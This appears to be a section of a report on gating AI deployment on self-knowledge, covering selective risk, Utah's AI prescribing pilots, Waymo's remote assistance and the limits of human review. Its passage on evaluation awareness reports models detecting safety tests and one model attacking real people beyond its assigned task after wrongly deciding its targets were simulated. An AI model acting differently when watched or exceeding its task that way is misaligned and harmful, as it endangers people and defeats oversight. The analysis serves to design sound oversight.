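A measurement of one model version's self-knowledge can support a decision to release that version only if someone decided beforehand what result would be good enough. A *deployment gate* is a condition that a system must meet before its developer releases it, gives it more autonomy or reviews less of its work. A gate on self-knowledge has to specify what to measure, which cases to test, what margin to require and which changes make the result out of date.

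### What the gate should measure

Average confidence is a poor measure for the gate because it can match the success rate even when the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the invented Model A. Selective risk is better because it measures how often the answers people receive are wrong. The gate also needs a minimum coverage, or a system could pass by declining almost everything. A gate for a medical assistant might require it to answer at least 80% of questions and get at most 2% of those answers wrong.

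Even then, a low error rate can come from good answers or from good judgment about which answers to withhold. Two hypothetical assistants, P and Q, both pass this gate. P answers every question. Q withholds 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.75. The developer then offers both to a harder group of patients, where each would get 10% of questions wrong if it answered them all, and Q's judgment is as good as before.

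| | Wrong if it answered everything | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk, harder patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant P | 2% | 100% | 2% | 10% |
| Assistant Q | 4.4% | 88% | 2% | 4.7% |

If the patients never change, P is the better product, because it answers more questions at the same risk. But when its accuracy falls, nothing filters out its errors. A developer who expects the patients to change should set a minimum for discrimination too.

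The test cases should come from the intended use, and the developer must not have used them to train the model or choose the threshold. The people who mark the answers shouldn't see the confidence scores, which could sway them. To leave a margin, the developer can apply the limit to the upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. With 1,000 marked answers and a limit of 2%, a system then passes with 12 errors and fails with 13.

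With this margin, a system with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about 4% of the time, but one with a true rate of 1.2% would fail about 42% of the time, even though it meets the limit. A system needs a true rate of about 0.8% to have a 94% chance of passing. A larger test would fail fewer systems that meet the limit.

Some changes should close the gate until the developer has tested again:

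| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The test described a different model | Everything |
| Further training for another purpose | It can change when a model declines, as training for reasoning has done | Everything |
| A new tool, such as web search | The system makes different errors, and its confidence may not track them | Selective risk and discrimination on tasks that use the tool |
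| A new user group | The test cases no longer resemble the real ones | Selective risk and coverage in that group |
| New instructions or a new threshold | The system answers a different set of questions | Selective risk and coverage |

### What Utah's acne pilot can show

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health begin a one-year pilot in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The system needs self-knowledge to recognize a rash that only looks like acne, though not to keep to the approved list.

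ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes supervision that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the sampling as weekly. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

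Utah set stricter targets for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce lists them as agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. The table shows the highest true disagreement rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence. It assumes one prescription per patient and counts Nolla's first 100 patients toward the 500.

| Gate | Cases reviewed | Disagreements allowed | Upper bound if it barely passes | Upper bound with no disagreements |
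|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, stage one | 100 | 5 | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Nolla, stage two | 400 | 20 | 7.2% | 0.75% |
| Legion, stage one | 250 | 4 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Legion, stage two | 1,000 | 9 | 1.6% | 0.3% |

An error-free run in Nolla's first stage would be good evidence against frequent mistakes, but passing alone is much weaker evidence. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time, and one with a rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases, so a system that performs as well again could still fail by chance.

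Requiring no serious adverse events adds less than it seems to, because a clean record over 500 patients is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, or about one in 170. Topical acne treatments have decades of evidence, and a rate near that would alarm physicians.

The sampling stage has a different weakness, which is that it can miss every wrong prescription. If a physician checks one prescription in ten, each wrong one has a 90% chance of being missed, so 28 wrong ones would all be missed about 5% of the time ($0.9^{28}\approx0.05$). This is true whether the system has written 1,000 prescriptions or 100,000. Sampling is also slow to reveal a sudden change. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update raises its error rate to 2%. About 20 patients a month would receive a wrong prescription, but a monthly sample of 100 would contain no errors 13% of the time.

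These figures are all weak evidence about self-knowledge, because most patients are easy. Suppose that 5% of applicants have a condition that resembles acne and needs a doctor. The first 100 patients would include about five of them, and all 500 would include about 25. If the system referred all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. If it referred all 25, it could still miss up to 11%. Nolla could learn more without waiting for thousands of patients by testing the system on a separate collection of photographs of these conditions.

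Physicians in the first stage approve the prescriptions that the system writes, but this alone does not show how many patients the system turned away needlessly. A gate with a minimum coverage would also require someone to review the patients the system turned away.

The state's rules cover some of the changes that should prompt a new test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to approve in writing any change to Nolla's proposal, including its safety protocol. Whether a new model version needs approval depends on how precisely the protocol describes the system. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar cited in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, warns that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after approval with less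 scrutiny than it first received.

The rules for loosening supervision should also include a way to tighten it again. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants to propose benchmarks for moving up a phase and a procedure for moving back if results get worse.

In November 2026, Utah published a draft law on clinical AI that would make the difference between these stages explicit. It would define "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific person before that person receives it (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). Only Nolla's first stage meets that definition. Checking every case a week later helps the state decide whether to continue the pilot, but it cannot prevent the first wrong prescription.

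### Coverage and selective risk in real patients

Doctronic's renewal pilot has produced results much closer to what a gate on self-knowledge needs. TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

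If we treat the physicians' judgments as correct, coverage was 72% and selective risk was 9%. We can also estimate discrimination from the figures. Out of 1,000 cases, about 258 needed a physician's attention, and the system escalated 193 of them (75%). It also escalated 87 of the 742 routine cases (12%). For a yes-or-no decision, AUROC is the average of the share of cases needing attention that were escalated (75%) and the share of routine cases that were not (88%), or about 0.82.

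That number depends heavily on who decides what counts as an error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. By that standard, selective risk drops from 9% to 3%, and AUROC rises to about 0.89. But a second opinion on rejected renewals alone can only raise the agreement rate. A fair procedure would also send some approved renewals to a second physician, who might reject a few.

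Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The escalations don't come only from self-knowledge, since a fixed rule can spot a missing lab result. The results therefore reflect the performance of the whole system and are weak evidence of how well the underlying model judges itself.

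Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% target that Utah set for Legion. But a trivial disagreement lowers an agreement rate as much as a dangerous one. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that reported disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A gate could therefore set one limit for all disagreements and a much lower one for those that could put a patient in hospital.

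Doctronic's gate may also be stricter than the total number of reviews suggests. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes it as requiring 250 reviewed renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone in that class. Under that rule, a good record with blood pressure pills would not allow the system to renew asthma inhalers without review.

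### What company frameworks and the EU AI Act require

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. None of them sets a minimum for calibration or discrimination, or a maximum for selective risk.

Companies report related results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. For example, OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave error rates on factual questions. Customers can use such figures to compare models, but the Preparedness Framework attached no condition to them, so a bad result would not have obliged the company to delay a release.

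The EU AI Act doesn't set such a condition either. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their providers to state accuracy measures in the instructions for use. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Neither set of requirements includes a threshold for calibration or abstention. The Act does require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which covers changes to its intended purpose and changes that affect compliance and that the provider had not planned for in the original assessment.

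General frameworks could reasonably leave out a specific limit on error rates. A 2% error rate might be fine for a trivia app and unacceptable for a prescription assistant, and the company that trains a model often doesn't know which its customers will build. But then whoever deploys the system has to set the limit, and that may be a clinic with far less expertise than the developer.

### When the model recognizes the test

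A gate measures how a model behaves in a test, but the model may behave differently in use if it can tell the two apart. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees the same tendency in its newer models.

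A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the Mythos 5.2 system card, reports that a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, using readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states. The share was between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, the card gives little information about the direction or size of the effect on behavior.

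A model that recognizes a test might decline more questions than it would in use, which would make its selective risk look too low. These results don't show that this happens with ordinary medical questions, which may look less like tests than alignment evaluations do. The developer can still watch for higher coverage in use than in testing as a warning sign, because measuring coverage doesn't require knowing the right answers. If an assistant answered 70% of test questions and answers 90% of live ones, either the live questions are easier or the model has become less cautious. Running a sample of recent live questions through the test procedure would help show which.

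Loosening supervision in stages on real patients, as in Utah, largely avoids the problem because there is no artificial test for the model to recognize. But if the first-stage instructions include a line saying that a physician will approve everything, the model could behave differently once that line is removed. Keeping the instructions identical across stages is safest.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task during a cybersecurity evaluation. In replications, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Decisions to release a model or loosen its supervision should therefore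 depend on what it does in risky cases rather than what it says it would do.

### When the average hides the floor

A system can also pass on average and fail repeatedly on a few kinds of case. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would get four out of four attempts right. If $c$ of the six answers were correct, that chance is

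$$\binom{c}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets five out of six right scores 83% on a single try but 33% (5/15) on this measure. Multiplying the results for all four variants gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row across a family.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. On average, they got all 16 attempts in a family right 86% of the time, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster in particular families.

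When errors cluster, some patients face more risk than others, but the developer can list the recognizable cases where errors recur and have the system always refer those cases to a person. Such a list would be impossible if errors were random. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text. A developer whose system reads photographs, as Nolla's does, should be especially careful about relying on a good average.

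The results make models look somewhat worse than they would on typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People got 91% correct on the original question in each family. The benchmark measures whether answers are right, not whether models can detect their own errors. A self-knowledge test for release or looser supervision could use the same method, presenting each hard case several times in several wordings and counting it as a pass only if the system either answers correctly or declines each time.

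### Gating on a level or on a trend

All of these gates require the current version to reach a measured level. The alternative is to gate on a trend, loosening supervision because successive versions have improved and the next should be good enough.

The best argument for using the trend is that waiting can do harm. Marking a large test takes weeks, and meanwhile patients keep using an older version that may well be worse. Measured levels also go out of date quickly. Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues evaluated, 16 came out after the team finished collecting its questions. Results from one version also leave out what the developer learned from earlier ones.

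Developers can easily overestimate how much a trend across earlier versions adds to the evidence about a new one. Suppose a developer tests three versions on 500 answers each and finds 40, 20 and 10 errors. The error rate has halved each time, so the forecast for the fourth version is 1%. If we fit a straight line to the logarithms of the error rates and allow for chance in the three tests, the upper bound on the forecast is about 2.1%. A direct test of the fourth version that found five errors in 500 answers would give the same bound. But the forecast also assumes that the halving will continue, and self-knowledge has improved too unevenly between versions to justify that assumption.

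The developer can reduce the harm from waiting without trusting the forecast. Before release, it can run the new version alongside the old one on live questions and start marking the new answers without showing them to patients. It can also release the new version under the tighter supervision used at an earlier stage, so that patients benefit from any improvement while physicians check whether it is real.

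Trends are more useful as a reason to tighten supervision than to loosen it. If serious errors rise from 0.5% to 0.9% and then to 1.4% over three quarters, a sensible developer would restore review without waiting for them to cross a 2% limit. Responding to a false alarm takes up some of physicians' time, but loosening supervision in the hope of an improvement that never comes exposes patients to unchecked errors.

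## What people can and cannot catch

When a developer loosens supervision, people check fewer cases, so it matters more which ones they check. A *human backstop* is a person meant to catch or correct errors that the model does not prevent. A safety case can cite a backstop as a reason to tolerate an imperfect model, but how much the backstop helps depends on how cases reach the person and how well the person spots errors in them.

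### Two kinds of backstop

In *triggered review*, a person sees only the cases the model is unsure about. For example, a prescription assistant might refer patients to a physician when its confidence is low. In *independent review*, the choice of cases doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A clinic might audit a random sample, require a pharmacist to sign off on every prescription, or use an outside alarm, such as a rule that flags any dose above the legal maximum. The Utah pilots combine the two. The systems refer some patients to physicians, and physicians also check a sample of the rest.

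Triggered review saves a lot of work by sending people the cases most likely to be wrong. But it misses errors the model is confident about, because they raise no flag. With the overconfident coding agents described earlier, it would miss most errors. By Kaddour and colleagues' figures, if a team had checked only work that the reviewing agent gave less than a 70% chance of success, 72% of the failures would have gone unchecked when the agent did an ordinary review, and 45% when it hunted for bugs.

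Triggered review can also get worse without anyone noticing. If an update adds errors that the model makes confidently, the number of referrals and the mix of cases reviewers see stay the same. Only a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence can reveal the change.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. It flags 60% of its errors, and reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see. They fix 480, so 520 remain. In general, if there are $E$ errors, the model flags a share $f$ of them and reviewers fix a share $r$ of those, the number left is

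$$E(1-fr)$$

If the reviewers improved and fixed 95% of flagged errors, 430 errors would remain. If the model instead flagged 80% of its errors and the reviewers stayed the same, 360 would remain. Even perfect reviewers could not get below 400 in the original design, because 400 errors never reach them.

Flagging also gives reviewers more to read and can lead them to introduce errors. If the model flags 10% of its 9,000 correct cases, reviewers have to read 900 false alarms as well as the 600 real errors. If they wrongly change 2% of the false alarms, they add 18 errors.

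A developer could make the model flag more errors by raising the confidence threshold, but this would produce many more false alarms. If the model's confidence in right and wrong answers forms two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 80% of the errors would also flag about 24% of the correct cases. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 cases instead of 1,500. To flag 80% of errors without this extra work, the model would have to be better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

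Reviewers could instead look for errors among the 8,500 unflagged cases. If they audited a random 10%, they would read 850 cases containing about 40 errors and fix 32 of them. An outside alarm could be more efficient. Suppose one catches 30% of the errors that the model missed and wrongly flags 5% of the remaining correct cases. Reviewers would then read 525 of these cases and fix 96 errors. The table compares the designs, ignoring any correct answers that reviewers spoil.

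| Design | Cases reviewed | Errors left | Reviews per error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original triggered review | 1,500 | 520 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers fix 95% | 1,500 | 430 | 2.6 |
| Model flags 80% of errors, same false alarm rate | 1,700 | 360 | 2.7 |
| Original design and 10% random audit | 2,350 | 488 | 4.6 |
| Original design and outside alarm | 2,025 | 424 | 3.5 |
| Sign-off on every case | 10,000 | 200 | 12.5 |

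The audit on its own takes about 27 reviews to fix one error, so it is an inefficient way to fix errors. Its main value is in estimating how many errors remain, which triggered review does not do. If reviewers find 32 errors in 850 cases and are known to catch 80% of errors, the developer can estimate with 95% confidence that between about 275 and 560 errors remain among all the unflagged cases.

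Sign-off on every case leaves the fewest errors here, but only if reviewers still catch 80% of errors while reading nearly seven times as many cases. If their catch rate fell below 48%, sign-off would leave more errors than the original triggered review.

### Can people tell when a model is wrong?

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and people often do much worse. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers. In the first experiment, participants read the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

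| Model and questions | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' scores contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

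In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. Participants' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer may therefore trust a justification more just because it is long.

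The researchers estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits the argument in Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition that informative confidence can help users decide when to rely on a model.

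But matching the wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, even though the models were right only about half the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they probably had no better answer to give when they doubted the model's. Physicians reviewing prescriptions should do better. All three models are also old, so the exact numbers may not hold for current ones. Still, a safety case that relies on reviewers needs evidence that they can correct errors as well as suspect them.

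### Attention over a long session

Even reviewers who could recognize an error may stop looking carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command before running it. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, which suggests that they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

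In a more direct test, Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check, an outside alarm in this report's terms, blocked 89% of the same commands.

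Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers protecting their company's data might catch more. Even so, the drop during the session gives reason to doubt any safety case that assumes a constant catch rate.

In the published figures, people would also have added little to the automated check. Testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Whatever made the missed commands hard for the software to recognize probably made them hard for people too. An audit of unflagged cases could have the same problem. If reviewers in the earlier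 example caught only 40% of the unflagged errors they checked, the 10% audit would fix 16 errors instead of 32.

### When an agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from ordinary use of its models. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

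Claude's reasons for stopping support that caution. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before acting (11%). These are useful reasons to stop, but few are clearly about whether Claude's own work is wrong. By contrast, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). To estimate the flagging rate $f$ for a safety case, a developer would need to know how many of the agent's errors came after a stop, which the study did not measure.

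People supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show what share of errors users catch.

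In a separate sample of individual actions by customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks also produce more errors, people are less often involved where errors are more likely. The figures are rough, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The experiment with testers supports this argument. But a rule could require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, which is few enough for a person to read each request properly. The agent's confidence would not affect which actions the person saw, but something would still have to identify the irreversible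 ones correctly.

### Waymo's remote helpers

Self-driving cars use the same arrangement on public roads, where a missed error can kill someone. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistance staff do not continuously monitor the cars. They answer questions from a car's software, which can use or reject their advice. Waymo's staffing depends on this triggered review. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week. If they had to watch every ride, they could spend less than two minutes on each.

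Even when the software detects that it needs help, the person helping can get the answer wrong. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software sent a query to a remote agent about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so ordinary drivers make this mistake too.

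These findings are preliminary, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating. Senator Markey's office questioned seven operators of self-driving cars and reported that all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office said the Austin incident cast doubt on this. A car that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

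The opposite problem occurred in freeway construction zones, where the software did not recognize the danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes 13 entries into such zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the May incidents both to failing to recognize the zone and to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If the software doesn't recognize a closed road, nothing prompts it to ask a remote agent about it, so better agents would not help.

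Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated the software in June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which is a sensible response to uncertainty. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and allow more remote assistance once a car had entered one. Information about planned zones is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the car recognizing them.

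These changes did not solve the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective actions after May. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

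Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, and Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but that overall figure doesn't show their repeated failures in one kind of scene. On Interstate 280, a police officer who happened to be there stepped in, but a company can't count on that in a safety case. The ban is a more dependable safeguard because it keeps the cars off freeways whether or not their software can recognize a closure. Before lifting it, the state wants evidence that the cars have improved enough to reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

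### If self-knowledge is fixed

A developer who expects no improvement in self-knowledge should base the amount of independent review on the errors that the model does not flag. In the 10,000-case example, suppose that at most 400 errors may remain. Triggered review leaves 520, so people have to fix 120 of the 400 unflagged errors. If they catch 80% of the errors in the cases they check, they need to check 37.5% of the unflagged cases, or about 3,190. To get down to 200 remaining errors, they would have to check all 8,500 unflagged cases.

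The outside alarm described earlier reduces the extra reviews needed from 3,190 to about 1,380. Reviewers first read 525 extra cases, which leaves 424 errors. They can then reach the limit of 400 by auditing about 850 of the cases that neither the model nor the alarm flagged. This works only if the alarm catches errors that the model misses. A second model trained on similar data may be confident about the same wrong answers, so the developer should measure the alarm only on errors that the model did not flag.

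A stricter author could give the model's flags no credit, in case they stop working when the inputs change. People would then have to check a random 7,500 of the 10,000 cases to reach the same limit, instead of about 4,690. As in the clinic's safety case, this caution is easier to justify for fatal errors than for ordinary ones.

### If self-knowledge is improving

If a model's self-knowledge is improving, developers can reduce review as random audits of unflagged cases provide evidence of the improvement. Suppose a new version flags 80% of its errors instead of 60%, with the same false alarm rate. An audit of 850 unflagged cases would turn up about 16 errors instead of 32. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the developer would have a reasonable case for checking less.

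However, the same result could mean that the model hasn't changed and the reviewers now catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. This is a serious possibility, because reviewers may pay less attention when they rarely find anything. The developer would then reduce review when it had already become less effective.

A clinic can tell these explanations apart by planting known errors in the audit, much as Anthropic's test did with dangerous commands. If the clinic plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 40, their catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. If they catch only 20, the clinic should not treat a drop in reported errors as an improvement in the model. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may help them stay alert. The clinic must make sure no planted error reaches a patient. It should also make the planted errors resemble the model's real confident mistakes, because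 obvious errors would inflate the catch rate.

Audits also become less informative as the model improves. If it flagged 96% of its errors, only 40 would remain among about 8,100 unflagged cases. An audit of 850 would find about three, and the developer could easily miss a doubling of the error rate. Reviewers would have to read every unflagged case to find 32 errors, as the first audit did. This may not matter much for minor errors, because a doubling would add only 40 in 10,000 cases. For severe errors, the developer should keep mandatory sign-off or a fixed rule, no matter how good the audits look.

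Loss of skill is a slower problem. A physician who sees only referred patients gets plenty of practice with cases that are difficult for the model, but little with the routine-looking cases where it makes confident errors. New physicians might never get that practice. One remedy is to have reviewers decide some audited cases before they see the model's answer. This takes longer than approving a finished prescription, but it keeps reviewers in practice and prevents a fluent explanation from swaying them. It also lets the clinic compare the physician's judgment with the model's when neither has influenced the other.
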